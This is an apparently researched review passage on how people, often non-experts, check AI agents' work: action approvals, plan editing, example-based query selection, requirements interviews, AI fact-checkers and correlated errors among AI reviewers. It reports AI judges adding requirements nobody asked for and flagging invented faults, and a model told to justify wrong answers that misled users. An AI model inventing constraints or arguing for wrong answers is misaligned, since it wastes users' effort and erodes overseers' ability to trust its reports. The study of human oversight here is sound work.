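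Zhang and colleagues' tool, HANSEL, reopens the pages the agent relied on, with the same searches and filters in place, so that the user can notice a mistake, such as a wrong city, and correct it there. In a study with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster and with less effort when they used HANSEL. The tool selects the pages automatically, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their displays by hand. In tests, it found about 86% of the pages that mattered.

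### What carries over to non-experts

Everyone in the Magentic-UI studies worked for a technology company and had some experience with agents. Other people would probably make the same mistakes, because noticing a guessed ticket price or a missing side dish takes no technical training, but the percentages and times do not carry over to them. Some of the later questions were specialised, such as finding the right files for the dog genome. Participants also found the new interface hard to learn, and people less used to such tools might struggle more. The studies also told people to look for errors, which few users do every time they give an agent a routine task such as ordering a pizza.

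Experience with agents may matter less for checking their work than knowing how to do that work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes made an error the supplied checks did not catch. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of these errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

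### Editing plans and approving actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plans and approvals with people closer to ordinary users. It analysed results from 248 people recruited online, most of whom had some experience with language models. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. It ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

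| Share of tasks with the right outcome | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could see but not edit the plan trusted it, and most of those who could edit it did not repair it. The alarm plan was already right, and editing made it worse. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, whereas the spreadsheet users in Kumar and colleagues' study mostly left the agent's first plan alone. Even with these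 edits, plan quality fell slightly on average.

Having users approve actions helped most with the trip-planning task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Users could see this mistake by comparing the proposed action with the request, but more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at telling when to trust the agent. He et al. count any trust in an imperfect plan as misplaced, which is too strict, since one imperfect plan led to the right outcome 78% of the time without human help. But the currency plan never worked unless someone edited it, and most people trusted it anyway. Being involved also made the work more demanding and people less confident, whereas the checklist in the Magentic-UI study made people more confident.

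### Too many requests for approval

Commercial agents rely on approvals too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and start approving actions without looking at them.

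Some professionals also skip close review of an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. But an action such as opening a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays, and one felt that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

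Attention also seems to fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for treating human attention as limited, because a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Agents could ask less often and only about risky actions, but designers can't rely on an agreed list of those actions. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for risk, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

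In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised web agents live on sites designed to manipulate visitors. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser. Because they concentrated on working out the agent's behaviour, they were more likely to miss tricks on the page. When supervision helped, it was largely because people stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

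*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supervising such agents. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. Someone who is likely to miss an error on the screen may benefit more from an agent that runs into fewer risky situations than from another prompt.

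## Judging a program by its outputs instead of its code

People who cannot read a program often know what it should produce. The owner of the bicycle shop could not find a fault in the code that adds up the day's takings, but can add up the prices of three repairs. A checker can show the person a small case like this and ask for the right result, so nobody has to read a diff, an action record or a description of the work.

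According to *Generating Query Context for Relational Databases* (2026), researchers have spent more than five decades trying to help non-programmers search databases. In the earliest approach, users filled in an empty table with example values and the system worked out the query. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced APEL, which combines examples with a language model and lets people choose between programs without seeing them.

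### How APEL picks its questions

APEL works on queries in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases. Suppose someone wants the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A language model writes many candidate queries. APEL groups those that behave alike and keeps the 16 largest groups. Each group's share of the candidates is its starting probability of being correct.

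The code for two of the candidates looks much the same. The correct one finds students who own both a dog and a cat. The faulty one lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then keeps any name on both lists. Zhong and colleagues point out that even experts struggle to see the difference.

APEL therefore searches for a tiny database on which the two queries give different answers. In one such database, Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice" and the correct one returns nobody. The person sees the request, the database and the possible answers, and picks "nobody", which counts against the faulty query.

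Because people make mistakes, APEL does not delete a query after one answer. It lowers the query's probability using Bayes' rule:

new p(s) ∝ p(s) × P(r | s(i))

Here p(s) is the probability that query s is right, s(i) is the output of s on database i, and r is the person's answer. P(r | s(i)) is the chance that the person would give answer r if s(i) were the correct output. The symbol ∝ means APEL rescales the results to add up to 1.

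Suppose the correct query starts with a probability of 0.4 and the faulty one with 0.6, and the person is right 90% of the time. After the answer "nobody", the correct query has a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the faulty one 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the correct query's probability rises to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. A second right answer, on another database where the two queries give different results, would raise it to 0.98. If the person had wrongly picked "Alice", it would have fallen to 0.07, and it would then have taken two right answers to reach 0.86.

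To decide which database to show, APEL measures its uncertainty as entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). This is zero when one query is certain to be right and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database is the average drop in entropy that an answer would bring:

IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(p after the answer)]

In the example, entropy starts at 0.97 bits and falls to an average of 0.46, an information gain of 0.51 bits. If Alice Jones owned both animals, both queries would return "Alice", so the answer would not help choose between them and the gain would be zero.

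The database also has to be small, because the person works out the answer by hand. APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records at random, trying to keep the database informative, until it has a version with at most 30 records. In a simulation where every answer was correct, this method found the right query for 91% of requests, using about 10 records per request. The databases supplied with the test questions averaged 33,295 records and led to the right query for 86% of requests.

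Very small databases can be confusing too. People hesitate when a table places the United States in Asia, or when they have to find the oldest person in a list that contains only one. APEL copies most values from real sample data, and it avoids duplicate names where the sample has none. But the candidate queries often return different results only in unusual cases, so APEL relaxes some of these preferences when it cannot otherwise tell them apart.

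### Eleven non-programmers, 240 requests

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video, the students worked on 240 requests from Spider, a widely used test set whose queries database experts wrote in 2018. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each student answered about two questions about it. APEL pooled their answers and gave more weight to students who tended to agree with the others and with the model.

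The model was Codex, released by OpenAI in 2021, so its scores are no guide to current systems.

| Share of requests, by difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |
| Codex's first choice was right | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Non-programmers using APEL were right | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
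| Original experts were right | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |

The students improved on Codex's accuracy at every level of difficulty, most of all on hard requests. Only 72% of their individual answers were right, so it was important to pool them. Accuracy was 67% with one randomly chosen student's answers and a simpler way of using them.

The tie with the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts wrote their queries without a model's help, while the students chose from a list that usually contained the right one. The experts' 75% also depends on how the researchers judged correctness. Two of the researchers answered APEL's questions for all 240 requests and rechecked an expert's query when its output differed from their own answer. They corrected 61 queries, about a quarter. An expert error that never showed up on one of APEL's small databases would have counted as correct.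 But the researchers kept the original query wherever a request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

Many of the experts' errors involved cases that are easy to overlook in code. A query for the youngest person returned one name even if two people tied. A count of concerts per singer left out singers who had given none. Some of these were deliberate conventions, since Spider's creators favoured short, plausible queries at a time when models could not manage much more. Still, expert labels in this field are not very reliable. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the examples in one popular test set and 62.8% of those they could check in another, counting ambiguous questions as faults. In one case, an expert included kindergarten in a count of pupils in grades 1 to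 12.

The students were also interpreting other people's requests. One request was for the number of friends Kyle has, and the database could contain two Kyles. People making their own requests would know which Kyle they meant, so they might do better than the students. They might also be less patient. The students were paid, with a bonus for accuracy, and some still found the work boring and would not have wanted to do it again.

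### Choosing a rule instead of an answer

Several later systems also look for the most informative question, but they ask about the request itself. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) applies the measure directly to clarifying questions, and *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a tool that resolves ambiguities before a commercial system writes the query. *ARCS* (2026) favors multiple choice, arguing that free-text replies take more effort and can add new ambiguities. Users still have to be able to read the choices. In *PleaSQLarify*, Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) show users fragments of SQL, which they acknowledge suits mainly people who know the language.

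*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the choices in words. Its tool, Socrates, might ask what should happen when a table has several rows for the same user. The result could have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the right output for a specific example. They sometimes had to type out a whole table, whereas APEL lists the possible outputs, so the study isn't a direct comparison with APEL. It also doesn't show how well non-programmers would handle questions about rules.

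A wrong answer also does more damage in Socrates than in APEL, because Socrates permanently removes every program that conflicts with an answer. It found the right program in all 157 test tasks, but the simulated user in those tests never made a mistake. It typically needed four to six questions. If people answer each question correctly 88.5% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 61% would get through four questions without discarding the right program.

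### Setting a website's requirements

A database request usually has only a few possible meanings, but a website involves hundreds of decisions, many of which the owner has never thought about. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) try to settle these decisions before an agent writes any code. The result is a product requirements document, which describes what the site should do but not how to program it.

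An AI interviewer starts from a one-sentence request and draws up a tree of topics. The five main branches are the product overview, core functions, business rules, user experience, and "non-functional" requirements such as speed and security. Each branch divides into smaller topics. The interviewer takes these one at a time and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. If the user answers "don't know", the interviewer gives a simpler explanation. If the user answers "don't care", it moves on or tries another angle. After each topic, it summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. Once it has covered every topic, a model writes the document.

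In one example, the user wants a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and elsewhere in Latin America. The user ranks professionals as the most important readers, then chooses data-driven journalism over investigations, expert analysis and comparisons between countries. The interviewer uses these two answers to produce a slogan, a hiring plan and a policy on sources, and it drops market analysis from the tree. The user was also supposed to want live video and a fact-checking service. Neither was an option in the question about where to invest, though they could still come up under later topics.

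Zhou and colleagues built their test from real websites. A language model turned each site into a requirements document, which served as the user's true wishes, and then into a list of m separate requirements. The alignment score is the share of these that the new document meets:

score = (1/m) × (number of requirements met)

An AI judge did the scoring and gave half marks for requirements that the document covered too thinly. The average scores over 37 test cases were as follows.

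| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary chat, from 0.359 to 0.554. Claude gained only about two percentage points over a coding agent that asked no questions. Zhou and colleagues also call the documents expert-level, but even the best average left about a third of the requirements unmet. The tree's advantage carried over to working websites. An AI judge gave the sites Claude Opus 4.5 built from the tree's documents 0.656, compared with 0.338 for sites built from documents written without any questions. Human judges also favoured the tree.

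Interviewers did less well in *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models interview a simulated client about 101 websites and counted only requirements that the client had not stated at the start. The best model drew out 32% of them, and the models uncovered almost none about visual style. Zhou and colleagues' higher scores also count requirements that a model could guess from the first sentence, so a coding agent could score 0.48 or more without asking anything. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, but the lower one is probably closer to what an ordinary interview adds.

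### Simulated users who knew what they wanted

The scores in the table all come from simulated "non-experts". Zhou and colleagues gave a language model, DeepSeek-R1, the full target document and told it to play an entrepreneur with a high-school understanding of technology, answering from the document and saying "don't care" about anything it didn't cover. They chose DeepSeek because GPT-5 and Claude did not play the part properly and failed to say "don't know" or "don't care".

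To check the simulation, they compared its answers with those of people on 272 questions. The simulated user matched the people 67.7% of the time, and the people matched each other 72.2% of the time. But the people, like the simulated user, had read the target document. The comparison therefore shows that the model can look up an answer about as well as a person can, not that it behaves like a shop owner who has no such document and forms opinions as the questions come up. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their simulated patients' scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

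The only start-to-finish test of the interview with a real person involved ten websites and one hired non-expert, who worked from given requirements. The documents improved as the interview went on, and the participant said the method allowed detailed control. One person's experience cannot show how often others would misunderstand the options or give up.

### Training the interviewer on "don't care"

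Zhou and colleagues also used the answers to train a smaller model as an interviewer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The first version needed no expert. Its reward was

reward = −(number of "don't care" answers) / (number of questions)

so the model did best by asking questions that the user cared about. A second version added two rewards based on the target document, one for each topic that improved coverage and one for the final alignment score.

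| Average alignment score | Before this training | User's answers only | With expert rewards too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the document | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 writes the document | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The gain from users' answers alone was about one percentage point. Even this may be an overestimate, because these users were simulated too. A simulated user says "don't care" when a topic is missing from the target document, so the interviewer learns from each "don't care" that the document it is trying to reproduce leaves that topic out.

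A real owner may say the same about backups or password rules without realising that they matter. An interviewer trained on such answers could learn to stop asking about them. The evidence for this is weak. With Gemini, training on users' answers alone lowered the score for non-functional requirements from 0.539 to 0.522 and for business rules from 0.524 to 0.496, but with GPT-5 neither score fell. The training had covered only the product overview and core functions, which could also explain the lower scores.

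Zhou and colleagues warn that building on earlier preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work. Even with a good requirements document, the owner still has the original problem of checking that the finished site does what the document describes.

### When the right program is not on the list

APEL can only choose among the candidates it has. In the human study, the right query was missing for 12% of requests, and for 31% of the extra-hard ones. In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 to write text-matching patterns and simulated a person who always answered correctly. APEL's accuracy rose from 64% to 77% and could go no higher, because the right pattern was among the candidates only 77% of the time.

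People can pick "none of the above", but APEL still returns the most probable candidate, and it calculates the probabilities on the assumption that one of the candidates is right. Suppose one query finds the youngest person and another finds the oldest, and both return a single name when people tie. A database of three people of different ages is enough to tell them apart. After two right answers, the first query could have a probability of 0.98 even though it mishandles ties. Asking how to handle ties would not help APEL choose between the two queries, because they handle ties the same way. Anyone who read the 0.98 as the chance that the query was right would therefore be too confident in it.

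Better models include the right program among the candidates more often, but they can all miss the same alternative. In Xu and colleagues' test, all four models calculated the average rental price in the same way. If every candidate program does the calculation the same way, a system like APEL never asks the user about the alternative.

### What the outputs don't show

Two programs can also agree on every input tested and still differ on others. Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with earlier tools that stop asking questions once the remaining programs agree on a fixed set of inputs. Although these tools received only correct answers, they returned a wrong program in roughly a quarter of the table and data tasks and 15% of the image tasks. In most of these failures, the program behaved correctly on the fixed inputs but incorrectly on others.

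People who test by hand face longer odds, because they do not know where to look. If a fault affects a share q of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen trials reveal it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects one booking in a thousand, 50 trial bookings have about a 5% chance of revealing it, and the owner would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A tool that compares candidate programs can find the unusual case directly, but only if one of the candidates handles it differently from the others.

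Database queries like those in Spider suit this method because they only read data and return an answer. An agent's work usually has other effects too. Suppose two versions of the bicycle shop's booking page show the same confirmation, but one also emails the customer's details to the wrong address. If the owner sees only the confirmation, the outputs are identical, and any question about them has an information gain of zero. The confirmation also wouldn't show the owner that strangers can download the customer list. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this limit: APEL cannot tell a fast query from a slow one if both return the same result.

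Some hidden effects can be shown as outputs. A tool could list every email that a trial booking sends and every record it changes, so that the owner can judge whether each one should have happened. But someone has to know in advance which effects to display, and a security hole may have no effect until an attacker uses it. A formal specification can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it too protects only against problems its author thought of.

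## AI-written explanations and automatic fact-checks

An agent often produces a statement of fact, such as what a study found or what a contract allows. The user cannot run or try out such a statement and can only compare it with its source, which may be long. A tool can shorten this work by picking out the relevant passages and leaving the judgment to the user, or by having an AI read the source, reach a verdict and explain it.

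Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared these two kinds of help. They asked 162 people in the United States to check answers that an AI had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. For each article, the AI had filled in five fields: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, in one article, feeding the predators of a rare grouse cut nest losses from 53% to 22%, but the false answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

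One group of 54 people could open the whole article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that a standard search method had picked as the best match for the words of the answer. The third group saw only an AI-written explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
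| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If A is the share of answers that people accepted, C is the share they judged correctly, and exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then the false acceptance rate is

(A − C + 0.3) / 0.6

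The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so anyone who looked only at that row would miss that people with explanations overlooked most of the errors. They made up for it by accepting nearly every right answer. Whether explanations raise or lower overall accuracy depends on how common errors are. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, those with explanations would have had the highest accuracy, about 95% compared with 90% for those with the full article, but they would still have missed 60% of the errors. If half the answers had been wrong, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with the article.

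People also didn't sense that they were missing more. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. But the explanations raised trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

### Why passages did nearly as well as the article

Readers who see a passage can compare it with the claim themselves. Someone who reads that a study took place in Alberta, and then sees three paragraphs about the Scottish Highlands, can notice the mismatch without knowing anything about grouse. When readers saw an explanation instead, the AI had already made the comparison. They could not open the article either, so they could do little more than judge whether the explanation sounded right. Irons and colleagues connect their result with older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine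 gathers information for them but get worse at catching errors when it also makes the decision.

The three passages may not include the relevant paragraph, which may be why the passage group rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for the article group. Readers who see only the passages also cannot tell that a list of threats leaves one out if that threat appears elsewhere in the article.

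The effect of each kind of help also depended on how difficult the answer was. For simple facts (the place and the technology), the kind of help made no measurable difference to accuracy. The other three fields were harder because they called for a list or a summary. On these, people with explanations were clearly less accurate than people with the full article. People with passages also scored lower than the article group, but not significantly. Compared with the article group, people with explanations accepted more of these harder answers and people with passages accepted fewer. Irons and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that passages suit simple facts and that checking a summary may require the whole source.

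### An advocate in the role of an inspector

In this study, Irons and colleagues used the same small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, to write both the answers and the explanations. They instructed it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", including when the answer was wrong. But they told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Despite the instruction, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, which probably accounts for some of the errors that people caught.

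The 60% therefore comes from people who thought the AI was assessing the answer neutrally when it was arguing for it. It is good evidence of how far people follow an explanation they believe is neutral, but not of how often an honest checker would mislead them. A checker told to find faults would presumably object to more of the wrong answers, and people who followed it would reject more of them. It could still mislead people when it misses a fault, because it too will then write a fluent explanation of why the answer is right.

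*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at Google DeepMind, comes closer to that situation. The experiment used an assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. It was not told to defend the sentence. The main comparison used 280 AI-written sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant judged 60.5% of them correctly, while people working alone averaged 69.3%. Separate groups of about 72 people then saw different parts of its output.

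The people who saw only search results and quoted evidence scored 73.3%, the only significant improvement. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help, so the evidence did no harm. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored even higher, up to 86%, when the assistant was right. But they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out, despite warnings in several places in the interface that the information could be misleading.

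*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier study that compared retrieved passages with ChatGPT's explanations, found the same pattern. According to Jain and colleagues, retrieval avoided overreliance there too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but did not significantly raise it on questions the AI had got wrong. So the instruction to justify probably made the CSIRO result worse, but people also overrely on explanations from assistants without that instruction.

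The advantage of showing evidence alone may not last, though. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people again, after they had more practice, evidence no longer helped. The combination of reasoning, verdict and confidence score now lowered their overall accuracy.

Fault-finding checkers also report faults that do not exist. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes models that add their own demands when they check work against a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 frequently treated optional conditions as compulsory. False alarms barely change the risk that remains after a pass, as the earlier bicycle shop calculation showed. But they waste the time of non-expert users, who cannot tell an invented fault from a real one and may start to ignore the warnings.

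### A "verified" badge on a misleading claim

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that compares statistical claims in an article with the data behind them to check whether they are true. Its automatic checker runs on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The checker writes and runs code, draws a chart, and labels the claim "verified", "misleading" or "unverifiable", with reasons. Readers can also ask an AI chatbot questions, filter the data table or build their own charts.

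The researchers wrote an article about 1,724 films and planted six claims in it. Three were sound, two were misleading, and the data could not settle the last one. The 22 participants had university connections, used AI almost daily and were comfortable with charts, so they were better equipped than most readers. They chose which claims to check, and several people checked the same ones. For 79 of these checks, the researchers could compare both the participant's verdict and the automatic checker's with their own.

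| Researchers' verdict | Checker agreed | Participant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Data cannot settle it | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The checker answered "unverifiable" only once in the 79 checks, so it must have answered "verified" in 16 or 17 of the 29 checks of misleading claims, a false acceptance rate of 55% to 59%. It gave between 60 and 66 "verified" verdicts in total, depending on how it labelled the five checks that the data could not settle. Between 25% and 28% of its "verified" verdicts were therefore on misleading claims. At the same error rates, that share would be about 6% in an article where only one claim in ten was misleading.

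These percentages rest on only two misleading claims, and most of the misjudgments concerned one of them. In that one, the article noted that dramas had the highest average rating in the data and concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The statistic is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it, since people who choose to watch dramas may be the ones who like them. A checker that runs a calculation can confirm the statistic and miss the faulty inference. A participant's own chart of ratings by genre would also have put dramas on top. Catching the error required asking whether the statistic supported the conclusion, and participants managed this only slightly more often than the checker did.

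Participants could see the checker's verdict before giving their own, so their errors were not independent of its errors. Some also gave too much weight to agreement between tools. Ten kept investigating until several tools agreed, and one was "mostly sure" of an answer when both AI tools gave it. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, so their agreement was much like that of the guru's followers in Goldman's argument, although they sometimes contradicted each other.

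### Different models, same wrong answers

Users can get the second opinion from another company's model, though it may repeat the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

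Using models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only modestly. In the first collection, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. In the second, which also allowed for features such as shared architecture, the difference was about 7 points. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

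A model that checks an answer without a reliable source has to compare it with the answer it would give itself. If it would make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, it will pass the error. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each key overrated models that were less accurate than the one that supplied it, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

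Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the same problem with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore starts from

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, and each model gets wrong 70% of the questions the other gets wrong. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

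Across 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and Goel and colleagues leave its cause open. They also had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each of the nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

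Newer models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

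The shortfall seems to come mostly from the models making the same mistakes. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, even with the weaker models voting. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who did not know the law could not have told which model to believe. A few of the shared errors occurred because the test included questions about a document that the models had not seen.

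### What another check adds

The average share of errors that a checker misses does not reveal how much a second or third check would help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains this with a simple model. Let α be the chance that a checker accepts one particular wrong answer. The probability that a wrong answer gets through k checks is then

E[αᵏ]

where E averages over all the wrong answers that the agent produces. Suppose α is 0.5 for every wrong answer. One check misses half of them and five checks miss about 3%. Now suppose that α is 1 for half of the wrong answers, which the checker can never recognise, and 0 for the rest. One check again misses half, but so do five, or fifty. From a single round of results, the two checkers look identical.

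According to the same paper, a checker should be tested on the agent's own errors, because a checker that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss the kind the agent tends to make. Irons and colleagues asked a model to write their false answers, so real errors might have been harder or easier to spot.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this overlap directly, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This is a good reason to have a different model check the work, even if it shares some of the first model's mistakes.

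There is also evidence that strong models make quite different errors as checkers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks. These low figures don't necessarily mean that the models' errors are independent, because independent checkers would also share some errors by chance. If overlap means the errors two checkers share, divided by all the errors either makes, two independent checkers that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. The overlap probably also varies by task. Checking a report against a list of requirements depends on careful reading and on how strictly the model interprets each item, whereas answering a legal question depends on a fact that several models may have learned wrongly.

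AI checkers that are similarly strict may make the same errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI models that look for fabricated citations, found that checkers with similar false alarm rates made correlated errors, so adding another checker with a similar rate provided little new evidence. A lenient checker and a strict one may complement each other better than two lenient ones from different companies.

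### Products with a reviewing model

Products for office workers now include a second model that reviews the first one's work. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the Critique feature in Researcher, the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent that writes research reports. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the report and Claude then reviews it "to strengthen structure and completeness" before the user receives it. At launch, Critique was available only to members of an early-access programme.

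Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (about 14%) higher on a benchmark of 100 research tasks than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, according to gauravanand. That system was another company's product, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewer. Microsoft's breakdown, quoted by longform.social (2026), gives gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. None of these figures is a false acceptance rate, so a user still doesn't know what share of the original errors the second model missed.

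A companion feature called Council shows where several models' reports agree and where they disagree. The disagreements are probably more useful, because readers can use them to decide which statements to look up. Agreement is weaker evidence, for the reasons Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

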